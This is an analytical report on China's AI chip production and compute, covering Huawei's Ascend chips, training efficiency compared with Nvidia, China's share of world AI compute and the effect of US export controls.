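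Most of these chips are slower than Huawei's. McGuire rates Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 80% of an A100, or about 0.25 H100e. Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E is roughly comparable to Nvidia's H20, which equals 0.15 H100e. If all of the roughly 800,000 Chinese chips from companies other than Huawei in 2025 were in that range, they added between 120,000 and 200,000 H100e.

Huawei would then have supplied about three-quarters or more of the compute in Chinese-designed chips, from half of the units. Epoch AI uses 80%. If that share holds in 2026, all Chinese designers will make about 1.1 million H100e, a little under 5% of Nvidia's output. New chips such as Baidu's M100 could increase the smaller designers' share, but Huawei will probably still account for most of the total.

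### Nvidia's shrinking share in China

Huawei looks far stronger against Nvidia's sales inside China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story, that the company had about 95% of the market before the export controls. Its share fell to 55% in 2025 and 34% in the first half of 2026. Li (2026) says in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese designers had more than half by July.

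Huawei's share rose from about 16% to 28% in a year, partly because Huawei shipped more chips and partly because Nvidia's shipments fell by 44%, to 678,000 chips. If Nvidia had shipped as many as the year before, Huawei's share would have been about 22%, so roughly half of its gain came from Nvidia's decline. The whole market grew by only about 5% in units.

These are also shares of chips, not of computing power, and it is unclear which Nvidia chips IDC counted. Nvidia's revenue implies it had sold at most about 36,000 licensed H200s by late July. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a story on a Chinese news site, IDC doesn't say whether the 678,000 include the banned B200 and B300. Huawei supplied more compute than Nvidia in those six months if most of them were weaker cards that US rules allow, but probably not if many were B200s or B300s.

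Huawei's Eric Xu said in late September that Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Xu admitted that good market data was hard to get. IDC still had Nvidia ahead in June, though Huawei could have overtaken it since then. Xu also said that Huawei couldn't make enough chips even for its Chinese customers.

Supply is tight. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

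Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, argues that the effective gap with Nvidia is narrowing because Huawei can make up for weaker chips with better packaging, networks and software. That could help Chinese companies get more from each Ascend, but it would not increase the supply. Huawei's limited output still matters a lot to Chinese buyers, because its 880,000 H100e in 2026 would be more than six times the compute in all the H200s that Nvidia seems to have sold to China by late October.

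## How well Chinese-made chips train and run large models

AI 2027 describes the older technology available to China as harder to work with. Evidence up to late 2026 supports this, more strongly for training models than for running them. DeepSeek failed to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025, but by April 2026 it was using them to answer some of its users' requests. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has trained a large model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, which uses a lot of power. Its flagship site in Inner Mongolia still has only about 7% of the compute of the largest American site.

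### Why chips fall short of their rated speed

A chip's rated speed assumes that its arithmetic units are always busy. Engineers measure how much of that speed a training run really uses with model FLOPs utilisation (MFU):

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ rated operations per second

Training takes about six operations per token for every weight the model uses, two to produce an output and four to work out how the weights should change. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of the chips' peak computing speed that goes to these operations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends an MFU above 40% and treats anything below 30% as a sign of a problem. MFU usually falls as a cluster grows, because the chips spend more time exchanging data. On a 512-chip cluster, assigning work to machines far apart in the network can make training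 two to three times slower.

The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute measured these losses for *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a project that further trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro model on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. With the standard open-source set-up, MFU was only 11.67%, and communication took up 52.2% of the chips' working time. The programs for V4's attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant parts of a long text, spent most of their time moving data and used one type of arithmetic unit less than 10% of the time. After the institute reorganised the work and rewrote the slowest programs, MFU rose to 34.22%.

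Chip failures also waste time. If each chip in a 50,000-chip cluster fails once every five years on average, the cluster loses a chip about every 53 minutes. The other chips may then have to wait while the training run restarts from its last saved copy.

Nvidia's customers have the same problems. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for a training run on Nvidia B300s, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. At the chips' 16-bit ratings, the useful speed in these two projects was:

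| | Rated speed (trillion operations a second) | MFU | Useful speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, before tuning | 752 | 11.67% | 88 |
| Ascend 910C, after tuning | 752 | 34.22% | 257 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 21% | 473 |

The tuned 910C did more than half as much useful work as the B300, although its rating is only a third as high. This shows that good engineering can matter as much as the choice of chip. The two chips ran different models and tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that Huawei's chips are generally more efficient.

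### CANN and CUDA

Nvidia released CUDA more than a decade before Huawei released CANN, so CUDA has had much longer to build up documentation, tools and experienced users. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that developers often found CANN unstable and poorly documented. Huawei sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help move their programs from CUDA.

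The hardest part is writing kernels, the small programs that run on the chip itself. On an Ascend, the programmer has to cut the data into pieces, copy each piece into a small on-chip memory, process it, copy the result out, and time every step correctly. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) reports that AI coding tools almost never write a correct Ascend kernel on the first attempt, partly because their training data contains so few examples. Many of their kernels run but produce wrong numbers.

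Running existing models can also be difficult. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes an attempt to run two large models on 16 Ascend 910 chips. Both eventually worked, but the team had to patch the software twelve times, turn off several features that improve speed, and build extra systems to handle recurring hardware faults. The team considered the hardware capable and the engineering effort the main drawback, which is close to what AI 2027 describes.

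Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN were the only platforms that ran DeepSeek's V4 well on the day of its release. Only CUDA had done so for DeepSeek's previous generation. Huawei had a head start with V4, because DeepSeek gave Chinese chip companies early access and withheld it from American ones, according to AI Proem's *Part 2*. CUDA ran V4 well at release without that early access, which is a strong point in its favor.

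At the end of September 2026, DeepSeek also published Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed". Epoch AI wrote the same autumn that Huawei's CANN was still years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Both could be right, because Shan and Patel looked at software that DeepSeek's engineers had helped to tune. A small team with an unusual model gets much less help.

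The gap will probably shrink. Epoch AI notes that export controls push Chinese developers towards Ascend chips, and their work exposes faults that Huawei can then fix. Unlike earlier Ascend chips, the Ascend 950 also supports CUDA's style of programming.

### Connecting more chips

Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 chips with the company's fastest links. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 across 16 racks, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, connects up to 8,192:

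| | NVL72 (Blackwell) | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 SuperPoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 8,192 |
| Total H100e | 180 | 290 | 4,100 |
| Link speed per chip (terabytes a second) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| All chips can communicate at full speed at once | Yes | Yes | No |

The CloudMatrix has about 1.6 times the rated compute of an NVL72 and twice the total memory speed, but it needs more than five times as many chips, and its links are less than half as fast. It also contains 6,912 optical modules, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*, or 18 per chip, any of which can fail. The NVL72 can use simpler copper wiring because its chips sit in one rack. The NVL72's weakness is communication between racks, where the speed falls from 0.9 to 0.1 terabytes a second per chip.

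Distant chips in the SuperPoD may exchange data more slowly than its link speed suggests. Huawei connects 64 chips in each rack, joins 16 racks into a group of 1,024 chips, and links eight groups through another layer of switches. Each chip can send one terabyte a second into this network, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published how fast one half of the system can send data to the other half, so outsiders can't tell how serious the congestion would be.

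These large systems suit mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, called experts. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips leaves fewer on each chip, and the messages between chips are small enough for Huawei's slower links. In the Shenzhen project, communication between experts took 7.6% of the chips' time. The larger problems for Huawei were combining partial results from many chips, which took 25.2%, and passing work from one stage of the model to the next, which took 19.2%.

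The extra chips need extra electricity. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that 42 CloudMatrix systems draw about 23 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip and 1.9 kilowatts per H100e. An Nvidia B200 needs 2.17 kilowatts by Shan and colleagues' figures, including cooling and other data-centre overheads, or about 0.9 kilowatts per H100e. Huawei therefore needs at least twice as much power for the same rated compute. That matters less in China than elsewhere, because China has plenty of electricity and few chips.

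### DeepSeek's R2 and V4

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Chinese authorities encouraged it to train the successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. In August, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had not completed a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site (summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*). According to Tom's Hardware, the problems included unstable performance, slow links between chips and limitations in Huawei's CANN software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. These details all come from one newspaper's unnamed sources, but they fit with what other developers said about CANN at the time.

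DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The company uses Huawei's Ascend chips to run the model, and Shan and colleagues report that Huawei hardware has handled part of its paid service since the day of release. The chips' role in training is less clear. Huawei said that they did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, but did not say which part. It could have been pre-training, in which a model first learns from trillions of tokens, or the post-training that follows, which takes much less compute.

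V4's technical report doesn't state which chips DeepSeek used for pre-training, according to Zero Future Tech's newsletter article *DeepSeek V4*. Its author thinks they were almost certainly Nvidia's because CUDA is much more mature, which is a reasonable guess but not direct evidence.

According to a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2026 that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these could serve DeepSeek's current users and do much of its post-training. Post-training consists largely of having a model generate and score answers, so it needs less constant communication between chips than pre-training does. The leak makes it plausible that DeepSeek post-trains models on Ascend chips, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them.

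### A large model trained on Chinese chips

Other companies have trained models entirely on Chinese chips. The first such model was reportedly iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. Huawei later trained Pangu Ultra on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips, with a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 30%. The most important case is LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights that Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 Chinese chips.

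Meituan has not named the chips, but it says that they had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. Cunningham concludes that they were probably Huawei's 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or something similar. LongCat uses about 48 billion weights per token and learned from 35 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

If MFU was 30% and the cluster made progress 60% of the time, 50,000 910Bs would need about 34 days, so the claim is believable. Meituan also says it never had to return to an earlier version of the model because of a training problem. It has not published the length of the run, the MFU or the number of failures, so outsiders don't know how efficient the training was.

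V4-Pro's pre-training needed almost exactly as much computation as LongCat's, about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations by the same formula. If DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for it, the reason was probably convenience or risk, because Meituan managed a run of the same size without them. But LongCat is weaker than the leading models, and the chips behind it may not have been entirely Chinese-made, since TSMC made many of the logic dies in Huawei's 910Bs and their memory was largely foreign.

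### Training and running models compared

Liang reportedly counted four Huawei chips as equal to one of Nvidia's. Cunningham's estimates for the newest chips show that the right number depends heavily on the task:

| Measure | Ascend 950DTs needed to match one Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | 2 |
| Running models | 2.9–3.3 |
| Rated arithmetic speed | 5 |
| Training large models | 8–10 |

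If these estimates are right, the 950DT's rating in H100-equivalents understates how well it runs models and considerably overstates how well it trains them.

The training figure comes from a model, and Cunningham applies it to the older 910C too. The measured runs above suggest a smaller gap, since the B300 did only 1.8 times as much useful work as the tuned 910C. But that was a poor result for Nvidia, and at the recommended MFU of 40%, a B300 would do 3.5 times as much as the 910C. The B300 could also train with 8-bit numbers, which the 910C's hardware doesn't support in the format that DeepSeek uses, and that could raise the ratio to about seven. A ratio of eight to ten is plausible for a well-run Nvidia cluster once failures are included, but many real clusters do worse.

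Cunningham estimates that pre-training a model like Kimi K3, which needs about twice as much computation as LongCat, would take 49 days on 50,000 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of Nvidia's chips could theoretically do it in five days. The final run may be a fifth or less of all the computation that goes into a model, because developers first test many smaller versions. The longer training time on Chinese chips helps explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to save their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

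### Huawei's Horinger data centre

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest known Ascend sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, estimated its compute from satellite images, company disclosures and chip sales:

1. They measured the cooling units in the images and calculated how much heat these could remove. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so this gives the power each building can supply to its computers.
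2. They left out the North zone, which has too few cooling towers for AI chips. Four buildings remained, with a capacity of 286 megawatts.
3. They looked for signs of activity, such as water vapour or blurred colours from moving fans. Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026.
4. They estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales about four months earlier.

Epoch AI also assumes that only 76% of the racks are in use, the reported figure for the area. The three buildings then use 170 megawatts and hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, partly because no image shows which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the site's growth:

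| Date | Buildings running | Power (megawatts) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (estimate) | 4 | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projection) | 5 | 351 | 141,000 |

The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100e, 14 times as much as Horinger. The gap is likely to widen. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028, when Horinger would have less than 4% of that. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, but Cottier and Bye found none that was much larger. In AI 2027, the national site has 2 million H100e in February 2027.

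Horinger is still big enough to train a large model. If Huawei could run all of Horinger's 910Cs as one cluster, at the efficiency assumed for LongCat, it could repeat LongCat's final training run in about eight days. There is no evidence that Huawei can do this, and the campus probably serves many customers.

Cunningham seems optimistic in estimating that a 950DT needs only a third as much energy as a 910C to generate each token, which would put it level with Nvidia's best chips. In the projection for 2028, the fifth building would hold about 76,000 Ascend 950s and draw 135 megawatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, slightly more than a 910C. The 950DT's memory is only 25% faster than the 910C's, so most of the saving per token would have to come from storing the model's weights in fewer bits.

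## China's share of world AI compute

China had about 2 million H100e inside its borders at the end of 2025, or 9 to 10% of the world's AI compute. It will probably have about 3.7 million at the end of 2026, but only about 7% of the world total, because other countries are adding chips much faster. Counting chips Chinese companies rent abroad raises its share to about 14 or 15% at the end of 2025 and 9 to 12% a year later. AI 2027's figure of 12% in mid-2026 was about right for the compute Chinese companies could use, but too high for the chips in China.

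### What the published shares count

The main published estimates of China's share compare as follows:

| China's share | Share of what | Period | Includes smuggled chips? | Includes rented chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Known AI supercomputers | April 2025 | Only at known sites | No |
| Just over 5% | Chips, by owner | End of 2025 | No | No |
| About 10% | Chips, by destination | Since 2022 | Probably some | No |
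| 14% | Chips, by user | End of 2025 | Yes | Yes |

Epoch AI's 2025 survey of the large AI supercomputers it could identify put China's share at 15% and the American share at 75%. The 15% figure is often quoted as if it covered all AI chips. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from a Japanese bank, gives it as China's share of the world's frontier AI computing power.

The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's supercomputer data include only verified systems and should be read as lower bounds. That is true of the amount of compute but not necessarily of China's share, because the data also omit supercomputers in other countries. If they omit proportionally more of those, the 15% estimate of China's share would be too high.

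The 5% in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* consists mainly of Huawei's Ascends and chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export rules. The figure leaves out unsold stock, so H200s that Nvidia still owns in Hong Kong would not count as Chinese.

The 10% figure comes partly from customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news story, explains that these records are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Smugglers don't declare chips they carry in suitcases, but the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures suggests that some smuggled servers do appear in Chinese import records.

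China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to the same story, but only 10% of the compute. The average chip in China is therefore about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere:

(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.51

### Adding up the chips at the end of 2025

The 5% and the 10% are compatible once the missing chips are added to the lower figure. Just over 5% of the 22 million H100e implied by Epoch AI's smuggling study is about 1.15 million, and smuggled chips add another 660,000:

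1.15 million + 0.66 million ≈ 1.8 million H100e, or 8% of the world's stock

Moving the smuggled chips into China's column shouldn't change the world total, because Nvidia had already recorded selling them to someone else.

The sum still omits Chinese designers other than Huawei, which Epoch AI doesn't track. ChinaTalk estimates that they had supplied about 200,000 H100e:

| Designer | Chips | H100e |
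|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Five smaller companies | 195,000 | 36,700 |

Some of the smaller companies' figures stop in mid-2025, so the true total is probably slightly higher. With these chips, China had about 2 million H100e. That agrees with Epoch AI's statement that the 660,000 H100e it counts as smuggled were roughly a third of China's compute.

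Epoch AI more often gives the world total as about 20 million H100e, which makes each of China's shares slightly larger:

| Chips included | China's total (million H100e) | Share of 22 million | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.15 | 5% | 6% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.8 | 8% | 9% |
| Plus other Chinese designers' chips | 2.0 | 9% | 10% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 3.0 | 14% | 15% |

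Smuggling is the most uncertain part of the 2 million. If the errors in the estimates for smuggling, legal imports and Chinese chips are independent, China's total was probably between 1.5 and 3 million.

A Chinese government figure offers a rough check. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to an official speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations a second. If the speech meant 16-bit operations, which the H100 performs at about 990 trillion a second, this is:

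1,590,000 × 1,000 ÷ 990 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

That is close to 2 million, and the government may not know about all the smuggled chips. If the figure in the speech was for 8-bit operations, it would equal only 800,000 H100e, less than China's legal imports and Huawei's chips alone, so the 16-bit reading is more plausible.

### ChinaTalk's two estimates

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e has four parts:

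| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, the total is about 200,000 below the 2 million above, because ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling is lower than Epoch AI's.

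ChinaTalk gives a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, which it seems to have calculated by adding the low ends of its four estimates and then the high ends. The total could only reach either end if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a 90% range would be more like 2.2 to 4 million.

A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, tried to work out how much compute China needed, without seeing the first estimate. ChinaTalk's calculation has four steps:

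1. Chatbots, business software, recommendations, video generation and surveillance need about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Business customers use the most, about 50,000. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 H100e for this work.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, China needs another 128,000 H100e.
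4. Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because the rest are in transit, awaiting installation, in reserve or between jobs.

Together these give:

(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

This almost exactly matches the first estimate, which the second article gives as 2.7 million. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later gave a range of 2.5 to 2.8 million for the two together.

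The match is weak evidence because the second estimate depends heavily on the 20% figure. China would have 5.6 million H100e if the real figure were 10%, and 1.9 million if it were 30%.

The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips that are doing anything at a given moment. But the 559,000 H100e that it divides by 20% already include chips that are idle for part of the time. On average, training uses only about 34,000 H100e (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year), so about 271,000 H100e are busy:

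(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million H100e

The corrected total is 2.7 million with 10% and 900,000 with 30%. The demand-based estimate is therefore compatible with almost any plausible figure for China's compute, so it can't confirm that Chinese companies rent a million H100e abroad.

### What China added in 2026

Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire compute equal to about 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He counted rented chips separately.

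Converting it to H100e takes some care, because the B300 is especially fast with 4-bit numbers. Its 8-bit speed is about 2.5 times the H100's. Total processing performance (TPP), calculated at 4 bits, gives a higher rating:

13,500 × 4 = 54,000

54,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 3.4 H100e

Grunewald's forecast is therefore 800,000 H100e by 8-bit speed (with a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million), or 1.1 million by TPP. Epoch AI's world total uses 8-bit speed, so the 8-bit figure is the right one to compare with it.

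Grunewald's estimate of 590,000 Ascend 910Cs equals 470,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), which leaves about 330,000 of the 800,000 to come from legal imports, smuggling and other Chinese designers.

Huawei is on course to exceed this forecast, with about 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), because half of its 2026 chips don't need high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's estimate is in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The Ascend 950 is exactly twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so its TPP is the same for both.

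Legal imports have been small. IFP reported that Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China, and Nvidia's unsold stock later grew much larger, but only an estimated 30,000 to 100,000 had reached the mainland by late November. No one has published an estimate of smuggling in 2026. If smugglers brought in as much compute as in 2025, China's additions in the two years would be roughly:

| H100e added | 2025 | 2026 |
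|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 580,000 | 880,000 |
| Other Chinese designers | 160,000 | 220,000 |
| Legal imports | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 480,000 | 480,000 |
| China's total | 1.3 million | 1.7 million |
| World total | 13 million | 33 million |
| China's share | 10% | 5% |

The 2025 figure for legal imports is a rough allowance for a few AMD chips and the H20s that Nvidia sold before the April ban. The 2026 figure is the top of the range for H200s, to allow for weaker cards that US rules permit.

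China's total for 2026 could plausibly be between 1.1 and 2.8 million H100e. The lower figure assumes enforcement cut smuggling by more than half and Huawei ran short of memory. The higher figure assumes smuggling more than doubled and Chinese companies made and imported more than expected. Even 2.8 million would be only about 8% of the world's additions.

### How fast the rest of the world grew

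Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100e, so roughly 13 million was added that year. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the world would add about 33 million H100e in 2026 and end the year with about 53 million.

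Other evidence supports a figure of about this size. Epoch AI estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate 20 million would become 52 million. It also estimates 23 million H100e for Nvidia alone in 2026, although that is measured in TPP and could be as low as 17 million by 8-bit speed. Google's chips are additional. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom delivered about 2 million H100e of them, according to Epoch AI, as much compute as all of China had at the end of 2025.

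China's additions grew by about 30% in 2026, while the world's grew by 150%. If China had 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, its share changed as follows:

| Date | In China (million H100e) | World (million H100e) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.7 | 6.7 | 10% |
| End of 2025 | 2.0 | 20 | 10% |
| Mid-2026 | 2.8 | 33 | 8% |
| End of 2026 | 3.7 | 53 | 7% |

AI 2027 assumed that China's share of world AI compute would stay steady, which was right for 2025 but wrong for 2026. Smuggled chips kept the share steady in 2025. Without them and the chips from smaller Chinese designers, it fell from about 7% to just under 6% that year, which is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the share owned by Chinese companies has been falling.

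The fall in China's share in 2026 doesn't depend on the exact world total. Epoch AI expected the world's capacity to grow two- to threefold that year, to 40–60 million H100e. China's 3.7 million would be 6–9% of that.

The United States is also pulling ahead, according to customs data. 何 reports that the United States received 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% since 2022, leaving 22% for China and all other countries.

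IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China and no one smuggled any. A second forecast suggests a similar gap. If the United States receives 78% of the 33 million, it gains about 26 million, or 23 times the 1.1 million that Chinese designers supply. IFP's ratio may be higher because it expected less from Huawei.

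King projected that the compute China owns in 2026 would be less than 5% of what the United States owns. By the estimates above, the chips China made or legally imported that year come to 1.2 million H100e, just under 5% of America's new compute. Including smuggled chips raises the figure to between 6 and 7%.

### Testing the 12 percent

The table compares China's compute in Dean's forecast, and in AI 2027's own count for mid-2026, with estimates of the chips in China and of all the chips Chinese companies can use:

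| | AI 2027 | In China | Including rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 2.2 million (12%) | 2.0 million (10%) | 3.0 million (15%) |
| Mid-2026 | 3 million (about 12%) | 2.8 million (8%) | 3.8–4.5 million (12–14%) |
| End of 2026 | 4.8 million (12%) | 3.7 million (7%) | 4.7–6.4 million (9–12%) |

The lower 2026 figures in the last column assume that Chinese companies still rent about 1 million H100e, while the higher ones assume that renting has grown as fast as the world's stock.

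AI 2027 predicted that China would have 3 million H100e of compute in mid-2026, close to the estimated 2.8 million. Its prediction of China's share was less accurate because the world had about 33 million H100e by then, rather than the 27 million that Dean's totals imply.

By the end of 2026 China is about a quarter short of Dean's implied 4.8 million, and the world has about a third more compute than Dean expected. These errors contribute about equally to the gap between 12% and 7%:

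(3.7 ÷ 4.8) × (40 ÷ 53) × 12% ≈ 7%

Given the uncertainty about smuggling, the 12% share could be right for the end of 2025, but it is very unlikely to be right for the end of 2026. China would have had 12% of the world's 20 million H100e in 2025 if smugglers had brought in just over 1 million, which is within Epoch AI's range. To have 12% of 53 million a year later, China would need 6.4 million, so starting from 2 million, it would have to add 4.4 million in 2026. Chinese factories and legal imports supply about 1.2 million, so smugglers would have to bring in the other 3.2 million, more than six times as much as in 2025.

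Beijing could raise the share somewhat by letting in the H200s stored in Hong Kong. Admitting all 600,000 would bring China's total to about 4.3 million H100e, or 8% of the world's total.

Whether Chinese companies can use 12% of world AI compute depends on how much they rent. Renting may grow, since the largest cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in South-East Asia could reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents, or some 625,000 H100e. But the US rule of November 2026 now requires licences for new chips in such data centres. Renting would have to more than double in a year to keep China at 12%, so a share of around 10% seems more likely.

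Chinese demand may be growing faster than any of these figures. ChinaTalk calculates that China would need about 11 million H100e by the end of 2026 if its use of AI models grew fivefold, as world use has each year, and about 5 million if it only doubled. With 4.7 to 6.4 million available, China could meet fivefold growth only by keeping far more of its chips busy. ChinaTalk's method probably overstates how many chips China needs, so the shortage may be less severe.

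### China's compute and OpenAI's

OpenAI alone uses nearly as much compute as there is in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at 1.74 million H100 equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

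The comparison slightly favours China, because OpenAI's figure covers data centres that are already running, while China's includes chips that companies have received but not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. But Chinese companies had about 1.7 times as much compute as OpenAI if the chips they rent are included.

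OpenAI is not unusual among the leading American developers:

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |
| Total | 6,127,000 |

Together they used three times as much compute as there was in China. Google as a whole owned about 5 million H100e, but it rents much of that out to other companies or uses it for products such as search.

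China's 2 million H100e are shared among all its AI developers, video apps, businesses and government agencies. Unless China pools them, the gap between the leading US and Chinese AI companies is much wider than this comparison suggests.

OpenAI's compute is also growing faster. It roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the company's plans for 2026 point to similar growth. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e at the end of 2026. This would be almost twice as much as there is in China, and more than Chinese companies could use even if the compute they rent had grown as fast as the world's stock.

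## How much of the shortage is due to export controls

AI 2027 attributes China's chip shortage to export controls and a lack of government support. The controls are a large cause, but Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones, and since mid-2025 the Chinese government has turned away many of the Nvidia chips that US rules allow. Without the controls, China might have added 2.6 to 5.2 million H100e in 2026, instead of about 1.7 million. The United States would still have added five to ten times as much as China.

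### Lower spending by Chinese companies

American technology companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025, according to Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group study. Other estimates are lower, partly because they cover different kinds of spending:

| Source | Spending compared | US spending as a multiple of China's |
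|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI chips, 2025 | 4 |
| McGuire | AI data centres of cloud companies, late 2025 | 7 |
| Goldman Sachs, cited by McGuire | The same, 2027 (projection) | 9 |
| Goujon and colleagues | Data centres, 2025 | 10 |

McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they can't get chips to fill their data centres. The timing supports this only in part. Until October 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia chips with almost the full computing speed of those sold elsewhere, yet American companies were already spending five times as much as Chinese ones. The ratio doubled after those sales ended, but American spending was also rising fast for reasons unrelated to China.

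A lack of money would probably have limited Chinese companies even without the controls. Chinese AI developers earn little at home from chatbots and other text products, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society account of a large AI conference in Shanghai. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of stricter controls, also concedes that Chinese developers lack revenue and capital as well as chips.

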